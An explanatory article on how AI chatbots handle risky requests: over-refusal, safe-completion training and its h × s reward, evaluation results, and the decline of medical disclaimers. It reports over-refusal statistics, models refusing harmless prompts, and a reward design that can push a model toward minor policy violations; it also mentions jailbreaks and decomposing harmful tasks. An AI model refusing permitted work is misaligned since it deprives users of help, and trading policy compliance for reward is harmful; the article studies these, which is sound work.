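# Disclaimers, caveats and partial compliance in AI systems: do responses between refusal and full help reduce harm?

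## The responses between refusal and full help

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text. Before release, developers train these models further, partly to follow instructions and partly to refuse dangerous ones. A model can also respond to a risky request in ways that fall between full help and refusal. It can answer and add a warning, keep to generalities, turn the request into a safer one, or decline and point to help elsewhere. Developers and researchers disagree about whether these middle responses reduce harm. Much of the interest in them comes from problems with plain refusal.

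### How models learn to refuse, and why they refuse too much

In basic refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a written refusal, and train the model further on these pairs until it refuses similar requests. The pairs do not mark which part of each request warranted refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate refusal with harmless as well as harmful wording in these requests, so either can later trigger a refusal. For example, if many of the training requests about burglary mention locks, the word "lock" may become a trigger, and the model may refuse to help a tenant who has lost a key.

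This error, refusing a harmless request, is called over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines the typical case as a query that sounds harmful but is benign. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two test sets for over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless questions in risky-sounding language.

Refusal training can also make models refuse many harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports experiments that trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, until they resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts. Their refusal rate for prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20%, and the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% early and midway through training. Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products,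 but the mechanism does not obviously depend on size.

False refusals may be partly due to the replies that developers write for training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each training reply into a refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Training a model on the same stock sentence after thousands of different requests does little to teach it to distinguish between them.

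### Requests that could go either way

Over-refusal is clearly a mistake, because the request was harmless and a better-trained model would have answered it. Dual-use requests are harder to judge, because they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and nothing in the request shows which. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, gives the example of someone who asks about the tactics of people who prey on children. A worried parent or a predator could ask the same question.

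Refusal training handles such requests badly because it teaches a yes-or-no decision about the person asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows this with two prompts that request the same specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and o3, an OpenAI model that had refusal training, answered it in full. The second opens by asking how to light the material, and o3 declined in one sentence. Someone with a harmful aim could therefore get the specifications by using the first wording. The paper also points out that in a field like virology, a yes-or-no rule forces policy writers to choose between refusing every question and leaving a way to get dangerous details.

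Whether a request is dual-use therefore depends on its framing as well as its topic. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each presenting a single task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious framing. The prompts in a set involve nearly the same knowledge, but the appropriate answer changes with the framing.

The danger of an answer also depends on its uplift, which is how much it raises someone's ability to do harm beyond what they could do without it. A fact from the first page of search results gives almost no uplift, however alarming it sounds, while a correction to a procedure that keeps failing may give a great deal. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy on illicit requests uses a similar test of whether the response would make the harmful act materially easier. Anthropic also tells Claude to consider whether the information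 is freely available.

### Six responses to one question

Someone who asks a chatbot how to open a lock without the key might be a locked-out tenant, a hobbyist, a novelist or a burglar. The table lists six responses that cover most of the model's options, ordered by how much of the request they fulfil.

| Response | What the person asking about locks receives |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The main methods, with the tools and steps for each |
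| Full answer with a warning | The same methods, tools and steps, and a note that opening another person's lock is a crime and that a clumsy attempt can ruin the lock |
| General answer | The names of the main methods and the idea behind them, without tools or steps |
| Reframed answer | Concrete help with a safer task, such as how to check that a locksmith is honest or how to choose a lock that resists these methods |
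| Refusal with alternatives | A statement that the chatbot will not explain this, and a suggestion to call a locksmith or the landlord |
| Hard refusal | A statement that the chatbot will not help, and nothing else |

A partially compliant response gives some of what the person asked for, or gives it in less detail, and withholds the rest. The general answer is the clearest example. A reframed answer is different because it may contain as much detail as a full answer, but for another task. Unlike a reframed answer, a refusal with alternatives names other sources of help without doing any of the work.

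A response lower in the table is not always less useful. A tenant who is locked out may get more from good advice on finding a locksmith than from a vague account of how locks fail. A reply can also fit more than one row. Yuan and colleagues got a mix of refusal and reframing when they gave the drier pyrotechnics prompt to GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained by safe completion (its name for training a model to help as far as its safety policy allows). The model declined to supply the figures, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Researchers also divide the range differently. Uppaal and colleagues use four categories, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses five.

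### Changing the answer and changing the reader

These responses can reduce harm in two ways. One is by changing the content, as the general answer, the reframed answer and both kinds of refusal do. A burglar who receives only the names of some methods lacks the steps, regardless of his intentions or his respect for the law. This protects people only if the missing part is the dangerous part and is hard to find elsewhere.

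A warning leaves the content intact, so it changes the outcome only if the reader notices it, believes it and then acts differently. If the content is instructions for picking a lock, a tenant may well heed a warning about damage, since she does not want to pay for a new lock. A warning that burglary is illegal is unlikely to change what a burglar does, because he already knows that.

"Warning" is the general term here for disclaimers, caveats and interface notices. A disclaimer describes the speaker's limits or responsibility ("I am not a locksmith"), while a caveat applies to one answer ("this may damage an older lock"). Interface notices come from the product and not the model, such as a permanent line under the chat box saying that the system can make mistakes. All of these warnings work only by influencing the reader.

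A single reply can leave out the steps and add a warning to what remains. For some questions the two are hard to separate, because the safety advice is itself the sensitive information. Anthropic's constitution discusses a user who asks which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Someone who wants to avoid the gas needs the same fact as someone who wants to make it. Anthropic thinks Claude can probably say which chemicals people should not combine and why, but should be more hesitant when a user asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home.

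### What "reduces harm" is measured against

A general answer gives a burglar less help than a full answer but more than a refusal, so it can reduce harm only when it replaces a full answer. The best choice also depends on what honest askers lose.

Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. The model cannot tell these users apart, so its reply is in effect a policy. Anthropic's constitution lists considerations to weigh, including the probability and severity of harm, the number of people affected and the difference the model's help would make, but it gives no figures for them.

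The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Of 1,000 people who send a dual-use question, 10 have harmful aims. Each of the 990 honest askers gains 10 units from a full answer, 6 from a restricted answer and 1 from a refusal. Each asker with harmful aims does 500 units of damage after a full answer, 100 after a restricted answer and none after a refusal.

| Response | Gain to honest askers | Damage by harmful askers | Total | Total if damage is ten times larger |
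|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9,900 | 5,000 | 4,900 | −40,100 |
| Restricted answer | 5,940 | 1,000 | 4,940 | −4,060 |
| Refusal | 990 | 0 | 990 | 990 |

Refusal always does the least damage, and the restricted answer does a fifth as much as the full one. When the gains are counted too, the restricted answer is best with 10 harmful askers in the thousand, but only by 40 units. With nine, the full answer would be best. The restricted answer remains best up to 47 harmful askers, and beyond that refusal is better. If each harmful asker can do ten times the damage, refusal is easily the best choice, because the restricted answer then does more harm than good.

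The result is just as sensitive to how much harm a restricted answer allows. If each harmful asker could do 105 units of damage with the restricted answer instead of 100, its total would fall to 4,890, below that of the full answer.

Refusal can be the better response when the possible harm is very severe, even if harmful askers are rare. Anthropic writes that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. In the invented units, if one asker in a million is harmful, refusal beats the restricted answer once that person could use the answer to do about 5 million units of damage. A burglar cannot do that much damage, but someone with a biological weapon might. Anthropic also writes in the constitution that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. In the table, for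 example, honest askers lose 8,910 units when a refusal replaces a full answer.

An answer with a warning has the same content as the full answer, so its total also starts at 4,900. Suppose each honest asker loses 1 unit in time and patience by reading the warning. The total drops to 3,910, and the warning must then deter two of the ten harmful askers to make up the loss. The table leaves out accidents, such as the tenant who ruins her lock or the person who mixes the wrong cleaning products. Warnings can probably do more to prevent accidents, because the reader also wants to avoid the harm.

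Nobody has all of these numbers for real requests. The share of askers with harmful aims may be the hardest to get, because developers see what people type but not what they do afterwards. The comparison also requires knowing how much uplift each response gives beyond what a search engine or another model would supply, how much danger remains in a general or reframed answer, and how much value honest people lose when they receive one. For warnings, it requires separate counts of the people at risk of a mistake and the people who mean harm who change what they do after reading one. The table also treats each question separately, but a determined person can use decomposition, splitting a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. A restricted answer then does more damage as part of the set than it would alone.

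Different guesses about these quantities lead to different policies. Yuan and colleagues favour restricting the answer because they think a model can usually help at a safe level of detail and withhold the part that gives uplift. Others would answer and add a warning because they think most askers are honest and can judge a risk once they know about it. Still others distrust partial help because a general answer can convey the dangerous idea, as Uppaal and colleagues found on dual-use prompts, and because an attacker can combine several such answers.

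## The case for restricting the answer: safe-completion training

OpenAI's case for restricted answers starts from the two pyrotechnics prompts, where o3 answered the engineering version and refused the blunter one. Yuan and colleagues print parts of the reasoning o3 wrote before each reply. For the engineering version, o3 wrote that the user wanted technical calculations, then moved on to how to present them. For the blunt version, it wrote that the user was asking for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device, that the policy forbids help with weapons, and that it must refuse. The printed parts mention safety only in response to the suspicious wording.

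Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer rather than the prompt, because a model that learns to sort prompts may never learn what makes an answer dangerous. The specifications are equally useful to a bomb-maker however the request is worded, so a grader that looks for danger in the answer has much less reason to treat the two prompts differently. In a shorter account for the public, Yuan and colleagues add that the person asking could just as well be preparing a Fourth of July display or a school project.

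GPT-5's reasoning on the engineering version did mention the danger, describing the figures as highly actionable instructions on explosives. It then turned to what the model could offer instead. Besides the checklist for suppliers, GPT-5 offered a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers, so that a professional could fill in the manufacturer's values.

### Learning from examples

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier method that OpenAI used for o1 and o3. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, and each category has a written specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe.

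In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. To make one, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt, the specification for the prompt's category, and an instruction to consult that specification. The reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the specification, checks the answers, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. The training example pairs the original prompt, without the specification, with the reasoning and answer. Because the reasoning still refers to the specification, the trained model learns to recall it when it isn't supplied.

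In deliberative alignment, the added instruction told the model to decide between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training instead offers three modes, none of which is a hard refusal. If the request is harmless, the model answers directly. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives high-level guidance that nobody could follow as a procedure. If the model cannot safely help even in part, it declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests something constructive. OpenAI calls only the second mode a "safe-completion", although the whole method has the same name.

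In one training example, a user asks whether he can pay for a packet of gum and walk out with earbuds in his bag. In its reasoning, the model identifies this as a request for help with theft, which the policy forbids. It declines, mentions that shoplifting is illegal and can have serious consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This counts as a refusal with a constructive alternative, though the user already knows he could save up.

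### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, automated graders score them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The main change from deliberative alignment is in this scoring. Two graders look at the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline or minor violations. The other gives a helpfulness score, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward, *r*, is the product of the two:

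r = h × s

An answer can earn a high *h* through either direct or indirect help. Direct help does what the user asked. Indirect help serves the user's wider goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a relevant alternative.

The following scores are invented, for a dual-use question like the one about locks.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
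|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Restricted answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The restricted answer scores about six times as high as either the full answer or the hard refusal, which score almost the same. Training therefore strongly rewards a model for finding something useful that it can safely say, even if it isn't part of what the user asked for. A refusal with a very good alternative could also score 0.6, so the formula does not favour partial compliance over redirection. GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics was mostly redirection.

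The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores. The fuller answer breaks the policy, but its extra helpfulness more than makes up for its lower safety score, so training would push the model towards it. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy. A strict constraint would rule out every answer with a safety score below 1 and then choose the most helpful of the rest, which in this example is the restricted answer.

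How serious a violation can be and still earn a higher reward than a safe answer depends on how helpful the safe alternatives are. Suppose the best fully compliant answer has helpfulness h₀. Its safety score is 1, so its reward is also h₀. A violating answer earns more only if its h × s exceeds h₀. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, *s* must be greater than h₀. In the table h₀ is 0.6, so an answer with a safety score of 0.6 or less cannot earn more, however helpful it is. If the hard refusal were the only safe option, h₀ would be 0.1, and a full answer with a safety score of 0.2 would earn more, with a reward of 0.19. Rewarding indirect help therefore also makes the model safer, because a more helpful safe answer reduces the gain from breaking the policy.

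Developers could make the trade less attractive by scoring minor violations more harshly. Squaring the safety score, for example, would cut the reward for the answer with a minor violation from 0.63 to 0.44. Under a strict constraint, a small slip and a complete recipe both earn nothing, so a model that sometimes breaks the rules gets no credit for breaking them less badly. The product does give that credit, with a reward of 0.095 for the full answer and 0.63 for the one with a minor violation. Yuan and colleagues also mention Safe RLHF, an earlier method that treats harm as a cost and trains the model to keep that cost under a limit.

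The formula does not include how many users mean harm or how much damage one of them could do, so the policy that the safety grader applies has to account for both.

### From "instructions" to "meaningful facilitation"

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to suit the new method. The old policy was based on the prompt, and required the model to refuse if the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing or came too close to seeking them. Yuan and colleagues think that this suited early models such as the 2023 GPT-4, which did not reason before answering, but that newer models can draw finer distinctions.

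The new policy applies to the response, and its threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which is help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Such help includes giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data and supplying ideas. The policy allows some requests below the threshold, with restrictions. For instance, someone who asks for car thieves' most effective strategies may get a broad overview of commonly known methods.

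The user's intent matters only when they openly state a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a particular building. The model should then politely refuse, even if it would give anyone else the same high-level information. This rule makes sense because an open threat greatly raises the chance that the user is dangerous. But users can easily evade it by leaving out the threat, so the restricted answer has to be safe enough to give to someone who hides a harmful aim.

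Whether a general answer is safe enough depends on what the policy permits. If the policy permits an overview that helps thieves, the grader will give it full marks for safety, and training will encourage such answers. Uppaal and colleagues found unsafe general answers, and also found that some models change their behaviour after a minor paraphrase, as o3 did with the pyrotechnics prompts.

### The tests on ChatGPT prompts

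For the main test, OpenAI took about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. About 67% concerned illicit activity, and the rest hate, sensitive information or erotic content. Each model answered each prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the intent behind each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and automated graders marked every answer safe or unsafe under the relevant policy. Safe answers also received a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.

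Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The first, a controlled comparison, used two experimental models similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training after the initial stage, but one learned by refusal training and the other by safe completion. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. People used both of these products, but they differed in many other ways, including training data and general ability.

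GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 for all three kinds of intent, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on benign and malicious ones. The controlled comparison therefore supports the dual-use gain but not the 10-point gain on malicious prompts, which may come largely from other differences between the two products. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a stronger model also learns the method better, which the controlled pair could not test.

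On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than its refusal-trained counterpart. This is a plausible side effect of the reward, because a model trained to offer some help will sometimes offer too much. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably less serious.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. On this scale, a hard refusal scores 1, general safety education scores 2, and a concrete alternative that advances the user's stated goal scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point on malicious prompts by refusing more informatively, without even partly complying, so the larger gain does not mean that people with bad intentions got more of what they wanted.

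The smaller gains also call for caution, because OpenAI averaged helpfulness over safe answers only. When a refusal-trained model answers a dual-use question in full and the grader marks the answer unsafe, the average excludes what may be the model's most helpful reply, which could make the safe-completion model look better by comparison.

### How bad the remaining failures were

OpenAI also had a reasoning model that did not see the policy rate the potential harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood. In both comparisons, a smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe answers received the higher ratings. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such models "fail softer", giving less usable detail when they do break the rules.

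A separate test covered biology, where the danger depends heavily on how much detail an answer gives. Its 620 prompts included some that only appeared to be about biological risk. In the controlled pair, safe completion matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on both measures. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

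These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers. A model could in principle lower its share of severe failures by adding many trivial ones while producing just as many severe ones. For the main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also counted severity across all answers, and severe failures still became rarer. However, the 14.7% and 42.7% come from the comparison between products, so they do not isolate the effect of the training method.

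### What human reviewers thought

OpenAI checked its automated graders by having people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each pair, in random order and without the models' names. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3 and chose the more helpful one or declared a tie. For the safety figures in the table, OpenAI counted ratings of 2 and 3 as safe.

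| Result | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers rated 0 (clearly unsafe) was a third lower with safe completion. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. Reviewers also usually preferred safe completion when they chose the answer that best balanced helpfulness against harm.

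This is the best evidence in the paper that safe completion makes answers more useful. The reviewers did not know OpenAI's policy, the controlled pair isolates the training method, and the helpfulness comparison includes unsafe answers. The evidence on safety is weaker because OpenAI recruited reviewers with a good record in knowledge work, who may not be experts on explosives or computer intrusion. A lay reviewer may approve a vague answer that contains the one fact an attacker lacked, or object to a detailed answer that anyone could find in a textbook.

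The automated results have a different weakness. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and built the graders. Because the safe-completion model was trained on a policy grader's scores, it may have learned to avoid what such graders detect, which is not quite the same as avoiding danger. All the tests also scored one reply at a time, so they could not show what someone might put together from many partial answers. OpenAI also did not measure whether anyone did less harm after getting a restricted answer, so any conclusion about harm depends on the policy and the graders' estimates.

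### Similar methods at other developers

Other companies besides OpenAI have used this idea. Yuan and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, which was also trained to prefer answers that were both within policy and more helpful. The Chinese company Alibaba developed a more elaborate version in *Oyster-I* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the model Alibaba trained.

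Alibaba argues that many risky questions come from people who are distressed or misinformed, such as a worried parent who asks about an unproven remedy for a sick child. A flat refusal leaves the parent no better informed and may send them to a less careful source. Alibaba wants the model to acknowledge the worry, offer safe alternatives and point to trustworthy help.

Its method treats the conversation as a leader-follower game in which the model, as leader, chooses its response after working out how the user is likely to react. If a refusal would probably send the parent to a forum that recommends the remedy, the model should take that into account before refusing. The model also assesses the category of risk, its severity and the user's apparent intent to find what Alibaba calls the "pearl point", the most useful response that is still safe. Another procedure, linguistic backpropagation,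 uses feedback to revise the model's reasoning repeatedly until it leads to that response. Alibaba's stated goal is to maximise helpfulness subject to safety constraints, which on paper is stricter than multiplying two scores.

On a benchmark that Alibaba built for such cases, Oyster-I scored 0.56 for constructive help, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5. On the high-risk questions, however, 94% of Oyster-I's answers were safe, compared with 79% of GPT-5's. The safety result suggests that OpenAI's method left room for improvement on serious risks, but Alibaba chose both the questions and the definition of safety. Alibaba's claim that refusals drive people to worse sources is also about what readers do next, and *Oyster-I* supports it with psychological research on motivation and risk, which is weaker evidence than a study that tracked real chatbot users.

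Other researchers have found that models learn this style of answer from few examples. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and then check it, and adds examples for self-harm, where a refusal can itself do damage. Of the 524 prompts in these examples, 357 were designed to trick the model. To create answers to those, the researchers gave a model the plain version of each request and asked for a safe and supportive reply. They report that the trained model learned the pattern from this small set and still responded appropriately to disguised requests.

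The pattern can also spread beyond the prompts it was meant for. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a version of the open model Llama 3.1 that accepts the legitimate part of a request, declines the risky part, suggests an alternative and offers further help. Its training data included answers to harmless questions, meant to reduce over-refusal, and 65% of these end with a sentence hoping that the reply helps. After training on the full set, the model ended 20% of its safe answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around its safety training) the same way. Models trained only on the safety examples never did. This evidence concerns the form of the answers, and a polite, well-organised reply can still withhold the wrong part.

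*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It uses steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it is writing, to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. If this works well, developers could get much of the helpfulness that OpenAI measured on malicious prompts without giving partial answers. The case for restricted answers would then depend on dual-use questions, where the asker may need some of the content.

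### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI used the method in every GPT-5 model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for that release, credits safe completion for its fast chat model's significant improvement over the older GPT-4o on illicit requests. The same model did significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity. Resistance to known jailbreaks was about the same as before. The method may have less to offer for hate and sexual content because a general version of a threat is of little use to anyone, whereas a question about burglary often has a useful general answer.

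The approach was still in place that December, when OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used the term, opening its results on model safety with a section on safe completions. The section's main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. A hard refusal would usually pass this test too, so the measure alone cannot show that OpenAI still trains with the same reward. OpenAI also checks whether Astra helps with legitimate requests, and in some jailbreak tests it scores answers by whether they could meaningfully facilitate harm, which are both signs of continuity. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the previous models and is less likely to refuse harmless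 requests or add excessive caveats.

OpenAI has also extended the idea beyond chat answers. For agents, which can use software to carry out tasks, the tests cover the model's actions as well as its final message, since a careful message is little use if the model has already done something harmful. For users under 18, the policy sets stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on both.

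OpenAI still relies heavily on refusal where the possible damage is greatest, which is also where the invented example of 1,000 askers favours it. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra's response therefore again depends partly on a judgement about the person asking, although a flag on the user is harder to get around than a judgement based on the wording of one prompt.

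The boundary between restricting and refusing has continued to move. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted it for high-risk requests in both models in November 2026, after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside tester SecureBio describes an early version that ran without OpenAI's biological classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. This version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

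## The case for answering with a warning, and the case for dropping warnings

A developer can also have the model answer in full and add a warning. Researchers have studied this option mostly in medicine, where nearly everyone who asks means well and the main danger is that a reader will trust a wrong answer. Some want a disclaimer such as "I am an AI, not a doctor" on every medical answer. Critics see routine disclaimers as clutter that protects the developer more than the patient, and OpenAI has been removing caveats it considers unnecessary.

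### A disclaimer on every medical answer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, argue that disclaimers should be a fixed safety feature. People ask general chatbots about symptoms, test results and scans, although developers did not design them for medicine and nobody has properly assessed them for it. The answers often contain mistakes, which are hard to spot in fluent, confident prose. A patient who mistakes such an answer for a doctor's opinion may delay treatment or treat herself wrongly.

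They argue that better models still need disclaimers, because even a very accurate model cannot replace a professional and patients may overestimate a model whose answers never include its limits. They want a "non-optional" disclaimer in every medically related answer, worded according to how serious the question is, how much harm could follow and how likely the user is to misunderstand.

Other researchers ask for less. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) would accept either a generic disclaimer or advice to see a professional as the minimum standard for a medical answer. *Large language models in nephrology*, a review of AI in kidney medicine, reports that some experts want disclaimers on all AI advice to patients "at least in this early phase". This demand could lapse as models improve, unlike the one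 from Sharma and colleagues.

### The objections to routine warnings

A warning that a model adds to thousands of harmless answers takes a little of every reader's time, and it may also teach people to skip warnings, including the one that matters. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) raise this worry about arbitrary disclaimers and suggest that such disclaimers may serve to protect AI companies from liability.

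Their evidence is thin. They work for a foundation that runs a homeopathy teaching clinic, and they noticed the disclaimers by accident while asking four free chatbots to recommend remedies for 100 past patients. The chatbots declined to recommend anything 17 times. Ten of these refusals came from one chatbot, nearly all within two short periods in June and August 2025. Another chatbot recommended a remedy for a cough on 8 August but declined four days later when given the same notes. This pattern fits a change in the product better than a judgement about the patient, but it does not show why a company made the change. Reis and colleagues also infer from the frequency of disclaimers that developers know about their legal risks. A disclaimer can protect both the company and the patient, so the motive alone does not determine whether it is useful.

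OpenAI objects to needless caveats because they make conversations worse. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to its chat model GPT-5.3 Instant responded to user feedback by reducing unnecessary caveats and dead ends that interrupt conversation. Users can report that caveats annoy them, but they are less able to report the harm from a missing one, because someone who trusts a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

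### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, leaves room for some caveats. It includes "expressing uncertainty" and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Together with the March update, this suggests that OpenAI wants fewer routine caveats but still wants its models to express real uncertainty. A caveat like "this rash could also be an early sign of Lyme disease" would fit this approach better than "I am not a doctor".

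The Model Spec ranks rules by authority, and only those at the highest level, called Root, hold in every conversation. If a rule about disclaimers had a lower rank, a company that builds a health app on OpenAI's models might be able to switch the disclaimers off. To make disclaimers non-optional, Sharma and colleagues would therefore need a Root rule, and similar rules at every other developer.

Anthropic's advice to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message also applies to caveats. If 200 of them would otherwise take a painkiller that reacts badly with their other medicine, a one-sentence warning is worth the other 800 people's time. A reminder that Claude is an AI would probably help far fewer people, since most already know.

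Models don't always follow their developers' written rules, so researchers have to count disclaimers to learn how often models give them. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, and promises to report the differences in the safety documents that accompany its models. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against published rules of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but scored lower on OpenAI's rule about regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice. OpenAI's models did better on the rule against judgemental refusals.

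### The fall in disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

Sharma and colleagues made the best-known count. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 in each of five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, and asked a simple question about each, such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

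Between February and April 2025, the researchers sent every question and image to each model three times. They then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and checked the results by hand. The table shows their averages for the medical questions.

| Year of the models' release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
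|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The high starting point comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without it, the rate still falls steeply, from 12.4% to 0.97%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024, so the other models from that year must have averaged far less than 7.5%. Outside Google, most of the decline had apparently happened by then.

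Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The later figure does not fit the rates they give for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for 3.1% of the skin images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, which would mean that the overall rate roughly halved between 2023 and 2025, while disclaimers disappeared at OpenAI and xAI. At OpenAI, the share of mammogram answers with a disclaimer fell from 11.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 1.7% for the August version and zero for the November version.

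Sharma and colleagues queried the models through the programming interface for software developers. People using the website or app may get different answers, because the company can add its own instructions there, and they may also see a permanent notice under the chat box. This probably doesn't explain the fall in warnings, since the researchers used the same interface for old and new models, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how many warnings people saw.

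The most important limitation is how Sharma and colleagues defined a disclaimer. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, because it does not describe the model's own limits. If a new model replaced "I am not a doctor" with "please see a doctor today", they would count one fewer disclaimer, even though many patients would find the new sentence more useful.

### Why other studies find disclaimers almost everywhere

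Reis and colleagues found a disclaimer, a referral or both in 99% of answers. They took 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms and, in July 2025, gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, which produced 908 answers. GPT-4o rated each answer on a five-level scale, from no disclaimer or referral, through a general disclaimer, to advice to seek help urgently. Two doctors also rated 240 of the answers, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was moderate to substantial.

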